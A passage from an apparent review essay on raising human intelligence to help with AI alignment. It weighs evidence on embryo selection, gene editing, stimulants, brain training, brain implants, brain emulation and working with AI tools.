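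These multiples apply only to the children of parents who use the method. If selection accounted for 1% of births, the number of people with IQs above 145 in the whole generation would rise by about 2%. Only very wide use of IVF would make a large difference, and even then it would mostly add people within the existing range of intelligence. This could help if, as some supporters hope, a somewhat brighter population makes better decisions about AI, but it would not produce the people smarter than Einstein whom Yudkowsky wants to solve alignment.

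### Selecting again and again

Visscher and colleagues say that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to gain one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. They would need so many because an embryo may have the best available version of one chromosome and the worst of another, and the parents must accept or reject it whole. Stronger methods would combine the good parts of many embryos' DNA, or change the DNA directly.

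Shulman described one such method in 2009. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that it would compress many generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. It would go like this:

1. Scientists score a batch of embryos and keep the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new batch.
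4. They repeat the cycle until the score is high enough, and only then implant an embryo.

Each round begins where the last one ended. If every round added 5.7 points, nine rounds would add 51. At six months a round, that would take under five years, compared with about two centuries for nine ordinary generations. In practice, the gains would shrink because the embryos would become more alike. The score would also become less accurate as the DNA was reshuffled, for reasons that matter even more in gene editing.

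A variant of this idea skips the embryos. Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, a cell division in which paired chromosomes swap pieces and then separate, leaving each new cell with 23 chromosomes instead of 46. If scientists could make cells go through meiosis in a dish, they could score the results, join the best two and start again. Benson-Tilsen guesses that, once someone has invented the technique, it could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

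### Selecting chromosomes

Scientists might instead select chromosomes one at a time. Each parent has two copies of each chromosome and normally passes on a random mixture of the two. If scientists could always choose the better copy, and all 23 chromosomes mattered equally, the child's score would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the parents' average. With an *R*² of 12%, that is about 20 IQ points, more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos.

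Two parents don't have enough genetic variation between them to go much beyond this. To get a score ten standard deviations higher, scientists would have to choose each chromosome from about nine copies, drawn from around nine genetic parents. A couple would have to accept that much of their child's DNA came from strangers, which few couples who go to fertility clinics want.

### What works so far

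Every version of repeated selection requires growing reproductive cells in the laboratory, which is the part that has advanced fastest. In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi showed that mouse skin cells could be turned into eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder.

In June 2026 the start-up Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells, and those into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells. Langtree (2026) reprints the details in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*. The cells had begun meiosis and formed follicles, the small units in which eggs grow, but had not matured into eggs that could be fertilised. The company thinks it can mature the eggs because it has already matured follicles from donated human tissue. It would then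 have to show that the eggs were safe.

Other groups have got about as far. The Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* reports that a few human cells reached the stage of meiosis when chromosomes exchange pieces, but went no further. University of Pennsylvania researchers grew human cells into early sperm precursors inside living mice. Some of the cells began meiosis, but none could mature fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) questions some people's claims to have gone further with human sperm.

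One shortcut to making human eggs would be poorly suited to the repeated rounds of selection that supporters of strong enhancement want. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* describes how a team replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with one from a skin cell, which then had to shed half its chromosomes. So far it sheds them more or less at random, which usually leaves the wrong set. The method also uses up a donated egg each time.

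Even a cell with a perfect DNA sequence will not grow into a healthy baby if the chemical tags attached to its DNA are wrong. These tags control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns of tags, so some genes work only if they come from the mother and others only if they come from the father. Benson-Tilsen calls getting the tags right the main bottleneck for germline engineering, and nobody fully knows how to do it.

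| Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scoring IVF embryos | Companies sell it |
| Making mature human eggs from stem cells | Early egg cells only |
| Making mature human sperm from stem cells | Early stages, with disputed claims of more |
| Taking human cells through all of meiosis in a dish | Cells start but stop part-way |
| Building a human embryo from chosen chromosomes | Nobody has done it |
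| Editing one site in a human embryo | Works, but sometimes does serious damage |
| Editing hundreds of sites at once | Not possible yet |
| Giving an engineered cell the right chemical tags | Unsolved |

### Editing many genes at once

Editing would let scientists introduce good variants that neither parent carries. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect on disease and found that changing ten well-chosen variants would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1% and of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to 0.6%. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants may become technically possible in about 30 years.

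Diabetes and heart disease respond so well to editing because a few rare variants give strong protection and almost nobody has them. Depression has no such variants, so ten edits lower its risk only from 15% to 9%. Intelligence is probably more like depression. Visscher and colleagues didn't model intelligence, though they say editing could conceivably produce large changes in it one day. If each edited copy adds at most 0.15 IQ points, a gain of 50 points would take more than 330 edited copies.

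Scientists would also have to know which letters to change. Neighbouring letters of DNA tend to be inherited together in blocks, so if one letter in a block affects the brain, all the others will look as if they do too. *Why embryo selection for polygenic traits is wrong* (Birney, 2019) argues that this prevents geneticists from ever being sure which letter is responsible. The problem hardly matters for embryo selection, because the parents choose the whole block. It matters somewhat for repeated selection, since each round of meiosis breaks up more of the blocks. It is crucial for editing, because changing the wrong letter does nothing useful. If half of the 330 targets were wrong, the gain would fall to 25 points, and the other 165 edits would have added danger for no benefit.

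Visscher and colleagues agree that scientists know very few causal variants for certain, but expect larger studies and laboratory experiments to identify many more within a generation. Birney's "ever" may be too strong, since experimenters can change one letter of a cell's DNA and observe the effect. This is easier for a gene that controls cholesterol than for one that affects reasoning, because nobody can measure reasoning in a dish.

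*Nature* took the unusual step of publishing a rebuttal alongside the model. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) argues that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefit. The New World's *Critical Mass* sides with the critics and summarises their objections: editing tools sometimes edit the wrong part of the genome, one gene often affects several traits, and a variant's effect can depend on a person's other genes and way of life. Visscher and colleagues had listed these problems themselves. The two sides differ mainly over how likely science is to solve them.

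An experiment in September 2026 supported the critics. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes how Dieter Egli's team used base editing, which changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. The team targeted three genes in single-celled embryos and followed the embryos for about a week. In some experiments, every embryo had the intended change in every cell. But base editing sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, and it altered other sites as the embryos grew, leaving different cells with different DNA. High doses of some editors stopped development. Egli concludes that clinics cannot currently edit embryos safely.

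The risk grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with 330 edits would have about a 4% chance of avoiding serious damage. Supporters would therefore edit stem cells in a dish, read their DNA and throw away the damaged ones. This deals well with stray edits, but the surviving cell must still become an embryo, which brings back the problem of the chemical tags.

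### Testing the 50-point estimate

Benson-Tilsen's claim that germline methods could add 50 IQ points comes from a short calculation. A score with an *R*² of 12% has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. If scientists make a genome whose score is ten standard deviations above average, the child's expected IQ is ten thirds of a standard deviation above average, which is 50 points.

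The weak part of the estimate is its assumption of a score ten standard deviations above the mean. The highest score among the eight billion people alive is probably a little over six. Geneticists have measured a linear relationship between scores and IQ among ordinary people, and the estimate extends it to scores nobody has ever had. The gain would be large even if the correlation were lower. Herasight's uncorrected sibling correlation of 0.36 gives 54 IQ points, and its corrected figure gives about 67. A poor predictor with a sibling correlation of 0.2 would still give 30, though that falls short of Benson-Tilsen's cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations for a strong method.

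There is a decent argument that the line continues. If 10,000 variants had equal effects and each copy had an even chance of being the better version, an average person would have 10,000 better copies out of 20,000. Someone ten standard deviations above average would have about 10,700. That genome would have the better version in about 54% of places instead of 50%, which is much less extreme than "ten standard deviations" sounds. Visscher and colleagues also note that human studies and breeding experiments find that the effects of most variants simply add up.

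But the genome would still be unusual. People with an IQ of 150 have an average polygenic score only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The rest of their advantage comes from rare variants, upbringing and luck, which the score doesn't capture. An engineered child would instead reach 150 through an extreme polygenic score, which reflects only the few influences that geneticists have measured. Harmful combinations of variants might appear only at such extreme scores, and existing studies could not have found them because almost nobody has them.

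A trait can also stop being useful while the effects of the variants keep adding up. Genes for height might still add centimetres at 2.6 metres, well past the height at which the heart and knees begin to fail. Selection can push a trait well outside its old range. Poultry breeders have produced chickens that weigh several times as much as birds of the same age did in the 1950s, but many of these heavier chickens have trouble walking.

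Small side effects would grow in the same way. Carmi Lab says that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Herasight found no sign of substantial harm in a scan of 20 psychological traits in children, and its score was associated with slightly fewer symptoms of ADHD. But if a score raised the underlying tendency to some illness by only 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, the effect would be hard to detect in most studies. At ten standard deviations, the shift would be half a standard deviation, which would raise the risk of an illness that affects 1% of people to more than 3%. Helpful side effects would grow too, and scientists could choose variants that avoid the known harmful ones, though this would reduce the IQ gain.

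If the line did hold, children with an expected IQ of 150 would still vary widely. A score that predicts 12% of the variation leaves 88% unpredicted, so most of them would fall between about 122 and 178. Nearly a quarter would be above 160, compared with one in 32,000 people today. This strongly favours the plan, because a few thousand such children would include many more extremely able people than a few thousand children do now. But an expected IQ of 150 is well short of Benson-Tilsen's real target of seven standard deviations above the mean. Reaching that target with the same score would take a genome that scores about 20 standard deviations above the mean.

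So 50 points is a reasonable estimate from the statistics, but it is a poor guide to what would happen. Predicted gains of 15 or 20 points deserve much more confidence because they would keep the score within or near the range of people alive today. Larger gains can only really be tested by raising children with these genomes, and their parents would learn what was wrong with the estimate years too late to act on it.

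### Why evolution left room for improvement

One evolutionary objection, which Benson-Tilsen calls "Algernon's law", is that variants for higher intelligence probably have hidden drawbacks, such as a weaker immune system or fewer children, because otherwise everyone would have those variants by now.

This would be a serious warning about a drug or a single mutation that promised 20 IQ points, but it has less force against variants worth a tenth of a point. Natural selection can only spread a variant that makes a noticeable difference to how many descendants people leave, and the effect of a tenth of a point is so small that chance can easily outweigh it. New mutations also keep appearing, and most of those that have any effect are slightly harmful. Selection removes the worst, but many slightly harmful ones always remain. They may account for much of the genetic difference between people,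 in which case choosing the better versions is more like correcting errors than redesigning anything.

Evolution also favoured traits that left more descendants, but Benson-Tilsen points out that people might willingly trade some reproductive success for intelligence.

The objection is stronger when the total change is large. Visscher and colleagues modelled traits for which natural selection favours the middle of the range over both extremes. If that selection is strong, someone with a big change could be much less healthy or fertile, even if every variant involved is common and harmless by itself. They also note that variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that selection has been removing them. Nobody knows whether intelligence is a trait of this kind. People with very high IQs are not obviously sicker than others, which is mildly reassuring about genomes that resemble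 theirs.

### Editing the brains of adults

Putting the same variants into adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and the problem that embryos can't consent, but it would be difficult. In the first approved CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, doctors remove the patient's blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. They can't do that with a brain, so the editing tools would have to reach billions of cells inside the skull and make hundreds of changes to each.

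Benson-Tilsen lists further problems: the editors damage DNA, many cells would never receive them, and much of the variants' effect occurs while the brain is forming. An adult would get only the remaining effect, which Benson-Tilsen optimistically caps at two or three standard deviations. Visscher and colleagues are more cautious. They note that gene editing in living patients currently relies on single genes with large effects, and they don't know whether it will ever work for traits that depend on thousands of small genetic effects, especially in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

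## What trials on adults show: drugs, training, implants and AI tools

Researchers can test a drug or a memory exercise on adults within weeks, while a test of embryo enhancement would take a generation. The evidence on adults is therefore much firmer, but most of it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise intelligence beyond that of the most brilliant people.

Most of these trials report a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the treated and control groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A difference of 0.2 is like three points on an IQ test, and a strong method in Benson-Tilsen's sense would have to produce a difference of more than 2.5. The comparison with IQ is loose, because most trials measure memory or attention, often only for a few hours after treatment.

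### Stimulants

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants to try to think better. They usually take methylphenidate (Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for ADHD, or modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a dose of one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy people who had slept normally. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

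Some abilities improved more than others. Methylphenidate raised scores by about 0.4 on tests of recall and of sustained attention. Modafinil raised scores by 0.28 on tests of updating information held in mind. None of the test categories covered general reasoning. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers because they could not get the necessary data, so the true averages may differ somewhat.

*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), a smaller trial, compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine directly. Methylphenidate and caffeine each had a few small benefits on particular tests, and modafinil had none. Modafinil works better on people who are short of sleep, so it would be useful to an exhausted researcher but would not substitute for greater intelligence.

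Recalling a list of words is also very different from solving a hard problem. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to real work, giving 40 volunteers the knapsack problem. From a set of items with different weights and values, each volunteer had to choose the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. The problem has no easy shortcut, so a systematic search helps. Over four sessions, every volunteer took each of the three drugs and a placebo, without knowing which was which.

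The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. But they didn't find the best answer any more often, and the combinations they chose were slightly less valuable on average. Each move achieved less because their search had become more random.

Volunteers whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker volunteers tended to rise above it. The study tested only 40 people with a single dose of each drug, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, stimulants are a particularly bad idea for alignment researchers, who are presumably above average already and need careful thought more than persistence.

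*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students studied texts and sat an exam the next day. Those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4 points out of 72, those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9, and those who took only placebos averaged 37.8. These differences could easily be due to chance. But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect size, around 0.8. The title is therefore too confident, because the trial could have missed a gain as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found.

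### Brain training

In the *n*-back task, a person watches a stream of letters or shapes and presses a button whenever the current one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier (two, three or more). This exercises working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a few weeks of practice at a dual version of the task raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If this were true, anyone with a computer could raise their fluid intelligence this way.

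The finding has not lasted. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, combined the trials on healthy young and middle-aged adults and separated three kinds of result:

- On tasks very similar to the ones they had practised, people improved by 1.14.
- On other tests of working memory, they improved by 0.18.
- On tests of fluid intelligence, they improved by 0.007, which is about a tenth of an IQ point.

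The last figure comes from 33 comparisons with 2,729 people. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.5 IQ points to a gain of just under 2, so a useful effect is unlikely. Longer training did not produce larger improvements in working memory, and studies in which working memory improved more did not find larger gains in intelligence. Rodas and colleagues rated the 2008 experiments at high risk of bias because volunteers were not randomly assigned to groups. Each training group also had only 7 to 11 people. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises an earlier analysis of 87 studies that found the same steep decline, from about 0.8 on practised tasks to 0.3 on other memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests of ability.

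In a 1980 experiment, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon gave a student more than 200 hours of practice at remembering strings of digits, and the longest string he could remember rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had learned a technique for remembering digits, but his memory was otherwise no better than before.

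### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current through the scalp, which may make brain cells more ready to fire and so help people learn. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials in which everyone did the same training but half received a pretend current. The real current added 0.19 to working memory scores overall. It added 0.42 on trained tasks and 0.13 on untrained ones, though the effect on untrained tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only one of the 40 sets of results had a low risk of bias.

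A related method uses an alternating current meant to synchronize the rhythms of different brain areas. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found an average gain of 0.16 in accuracy and similar measures across 50 studies, but no reliable improvement in speed in the 18 studies that measured it. Most of the studies gave participants a single session. There were also signs that researchers published successes more readily than failures, which would make the true effect smaller.

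| Method | Evidence | Gain on memory, attention and similar tests | Gain in general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, one dose | 24 studies | 0.21 | Not measured |
| Modafinil, one dose | 14 studies | 0.12 | Not measured |
| Memory training | 52 comparisons, 3,737 people | 0.18 on unpractised tasks | 0.01 |
| Direct current added to training | 23 trials | 0.19 | Not measured |
| Alternating current | 50 studies | 0.16 | Not reported separately |

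Even if someone used all five and the gains added up, which no trial has shown, the total would be below one standard deviation. The combination would still be weak by Benson-Tilsen's definition, and the gains would be in memory and attention. The trials don't rule out a future drug that does far more, but they give little reason to expect that much from existing drugs.

### What brain implants can do

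An implant reads the brain by picking up the electrical signals of nearby cells. Software learns which patterns of activity appear when, for example, the patient tries to move a hand, and turns those patterns into cursor movements. An implant can also write to the brain by passing small currents into the tissue to make cells fire, but writing is much less advanced than reading.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known company in the field. Vance's *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive its implant, who moves a cursor with his mind. The device has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a human hair, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling computers and robotic arms and for turning attempted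 speech into words. A trial of an implant for blind people, which would have to send signals into the brain, has not started yet.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the large late-stage trial a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be able to join. Fierce Biotech reports in *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'* that on the last day of 2025 Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery during 2026. But by the company's own count, just over 30 people have taken part in its studies so far. Seven of them are patients in Britain, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink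 trial*.

Neuralink also has older and less famous competitors. When Neuralink had only seven users, Neurotech Reports noted that Blackrock Neurotech had implanted devices in far more people. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel, which is safer but gives a less detailed signal. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain.

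The speeds are impressive for people who could otherwise hardly communicate. In 2024 Neuralink said Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second and its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded speech from a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, got more than 97% of words right for a man with the same disease, at about half that speed. People normally talk at around 160 words a minute. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes patients using such systems at home at speeds approaching natural conversation.

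All this restores abilities that healthy people already have. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues reported the closest thing to an implant that improves thinking. They recorded patterns of activity from the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, and played them back while people with epilepsy did memory tests. The patients' scores rose by about a third. However, they had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, many already had poor memories, and the tests did not involve reasoning.

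### Merging with AI

Musk wants implants to do more than treat patients, because he argues that AI will leave people behind unless they merge with it. In his view, people are already partly cyborgs, since their phones give them access to enormous knowledge and computing power, but typing with their thumbs makes the link slow. He thinks an implant that carried much more information each second would let a person and an AI think together. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, observe that it is much less clear how this would work.

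There is good evidence that bandwidth is the wrong thing to improve. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated that people express or act on around 10 bits per second in tasks such as typing, talking and playing video games, even though their senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in the brain, and predict that someone with a high-bandwidth implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

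Suppose a scientist spends six months, or about a thousand working hours, on a 10,000-word paper. Typing it at 40 words a minute takes a little over four hours. An implant that sent words to the computer instantly would therefore save about 0.4% of the scientist's time, and the rest would still be spent working out what to say.

Implants that send information into the brain face a similar limit. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* points out that people already take in information from the internet well by looking at screens. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to a person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way. Nobody knows how the brain stores a belief, so nobody knows what the implant should write. If neuroscientists began to find out, AI developers might be able to use the discovery before doctors could.

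A defender of merging could reply that it aims at more than faster typing. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through some 200 million nerve fibres, and both contribute to thoughts that feel like one person's. A computer connected that closely might become something like a third hemisphere. A device with a thousand or so electrodes is very far from that. Supporters of strong enhancement guess that a large effect would take more than a million connections, and present electrodes kill some of the cells around them. These supporters would rather link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because living tissue can adapt to signals from other living tissue, while programmers don't know what code would be useful to a brain.

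*If Anyone Builds It* compares the race between enhanced humans and AI to a race between cyborg horses and cars in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. Engineers would have learned to build a racing car long before an equally fast cyborg horse, even if they had started on the horse twenty years earlier, though physics allows both. And if a person with an implant could run ten computers at once, an AI could run a million and think thousands of times faster.

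The comparison with horses and cars is persuasive if AI development doesn't slow down. It would not apply if people stopped building more capable AI, a choice horses never had about cars. *If Anyone Builds It* can therefore say that people will never keep pace with AI and still support enhancing them to help find a way out.

Merging with AI also wouldn't be wise until someone had solved alignment, the problem merging is supposed to avoid. If the machine half of a merged mind does most of the thinking, it largely determines what the whole mind wants and does. A person joined to a misaligned AI would be no safer than a person facing one, and might be less likely to notice the danger.

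A formal model runs into the same difficulty. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares adding a computer to the brain with adding brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. A person's total capacity is the sum of the natural brain and whatever has been added, and the capacity of AI grows exponentially. The conclusions come from two assumptions:

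- A larger organoid is a greater threat to the person's identity.
- Only brain tissue can give real consent, so a machine cannot make the person's most important decisions.

With a computer alone, the person's ability to give real consent stops growing once the natural brain is fully occupied, so AI eventually pulls ahead. Organoids have no such limit in the model, but they put the person's identity at risk. Kitamura therefore prefers a hybrid, in which the computer provides part of the extra capacity so the organoid can be smaller.

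The model contains no data and assumes that tissue can be added without limit. The hybrid avoids the ceiling on consent only if the organoid keeps growing, which brings back the threat to identity. If AI capacity doubled every year, the person would need the capacity of about a thousand brains to keep up within ten years. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast the technology could develop, but the cyborg horse comparison depends on that speed.

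### Brain emulation

An emulated brain could run faster than a living one and copy itself, so it might keep pace with AI for longer than a person with an implant. Nobody is close to making one. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how cells change over minutes and days, which learning requires. Engineers would have to fill the gaps by trial and error until the emulation behaved sensibly, and the result might reason like a person without caring about what people care about. The brain areas most involved in motivation are among the more varied and harder to model, so errors might appear in an emulation's values before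 its reasoning. Partial success would be dangerous too, because a working model of how the brain learns could show AI developers how to build AGI that wasn't based on a human mind. Emulation therefore makes sense as a safeguard only if a halt stops people from using the research that way.

### People working with AI

For now, giving adults an AI is the most powerful way to increase what they can do, but it is less clear whether this counts as enhancing them. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which change how a person's mind works, from tools, and use "intellectual augmentation" as a broader term for both. A calculator, for example, is a tool because it does the multiplication for someone without improving their arithmetic.

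*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports the first careful trial of AI on experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers worked on large software projects that they knew well, and each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

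METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with better AI tools, and published its first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though the uncertainty ranges of both estimates included no effect. AI had become so popular that many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and some people refused to take part. The remaining tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped least, so METR thought the true benefit was larger. AI has improved greatly since the original trial, so the slowdown of early 2025 is weak evidence about programmers today, but the trial still shows that skilled people can be badly wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

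Trials with doctors measure the quality of decisions more directly. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors descriptions of difficult cases and asked how they would manage them. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual reference sources, and spent longer on each case. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who had its help, so the trial found no evidence that the doctors improved on GPT-4's performance.

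*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better, especially when the task was to make a decision.

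Suppose, for example, that a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong answers but also replaces one in ten of its right answers with wrong ones. If the AI is right 50% of the time, the reviewer raises its accuracy to 70%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 5 answers in every hundred but spoils 9, so accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer is just as able in the second case, but the AI is accurate enough that the reviewer's changes do more harm than good.

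### Better judgement or more output?

Someone who uses AI to produce twice as many alignment proposals doesn't help much if they can't tell which are sound, and they might make things worse by giving everyone else more to check.

People do not reliably notice when an AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in large language model assisted diagnostic reasoning among AI-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a set of cases with advice from an AI. The researchers put errors into some of the advice given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice. All of them had taken a course on using AI critically and were free to ignore the advice.

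AI can also lead people to misjudge how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test with the help of ChatGPT. They got about three more right than people normally do without help, but overestimated their score by about four. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study compared them with earlier test-takers and was not a randomised trial. The overconfidence is easier to establish, since it only requires comparing people's estimates with their actual scores. Supporters of enhancement want people who can recognise when they don't know something, and this study suggests that ordinary use of AI may make people worse at that.

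The researchers in both studies knew the right answers, but no one has them for alignment, so an alignment researcher misled by an AI might never find out. Someone who has seen an AI be right many times will also be less inclined to check it.

### Learning and dependence

A tool can still become an enhancement if people learn from using it, which researchers can check by testing them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students who had only their books and notes. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints that teachers had prepared and didn't reveal the answers. It raised practice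 scores by 127%, but the students who used it did not score significantly better or worse in the exam than those who had never had a chatbot.

AI assistance can also make adults learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster. On a quiz about what they had just done, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those who asked the AI to explain ideas did fairly well, while those who let it write the code did badly.

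AI can be designed to teach. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-run physics classes for 194 Harvard students. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had instructed the tutor to take students through one step at a time and make them do the thinking. Early results from brain training also looked promising, and this trial covered only two lessons. It shows that students learned particular material faster, but leaves open whether they became better at learning or reasoning in general.

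These results suggest two futures for AI as a thinking tool. In one, which is already happening, people hand over more and more of their work because the AI does it faster and often better. They still choose the goals and decide when to accept the result. Those are important jobs, but people who no longer do the underlying work will gradually lose the knowledge they need to do them well. A programmer who can't find an error without help is in a poor position to supervise an AI that may have introduced one. Such a person has hardly been enhanced, because they have become less capable even though they and the AI can do more together.

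In the other, people use AI as the Harvard students did, to become more able themselves. This is slower, because a tutor that makes its students think takes longer than an assistant that gives them the answer. Companies in a race have little reason to accept the delay, and AI developers have the best tools and the most practice at using them. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that much of the benefit goes first to AI developers. A halt would ease the pressure, and alignment researchers could then spend months with an AI tutor that showed them plausible but flawed safety arguments, let them search for the flaw, and told them what they had missed. Teachers have long trained judgement in roughly this way, and an AI could supply far more examples than any teacher. Researchers could try this now by training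 people on published arguments whose flaws were discovered later, then testing them on new arguments without the AI.

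## What studies of very able people show

No drug, implant or training programme has given anyone the level of ability that supporters of strong enhancement want. But a few people already have it, and researchers have followed some of them from childhood into middle age. Studies of their careers are the closest thing to a trial of strong enhancement, although their ability was not randomly assigned.

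### Children who sat a university entrance test

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University. The project found most of its roughly 5,000 participants by letting children of 12 or 13 who were in the top 3% on a school test take the SAT, which American universities use to choose among applicants of 17 or 18 (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). The SAT can distinguish among very able children, who all score near the maximum on school tests. Because few of the children had studied algebra, it also measured their reasoning more than their schooling.

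Members of more selective groups went on to achieve more. By age 33, about 25% of those from the top 1 in 100 had a doctorate, which here includes degrees in law and medicine. The figure was just over 30% for the top 1 in 200 and about 50% for children whose maths scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1% for Americans in general.

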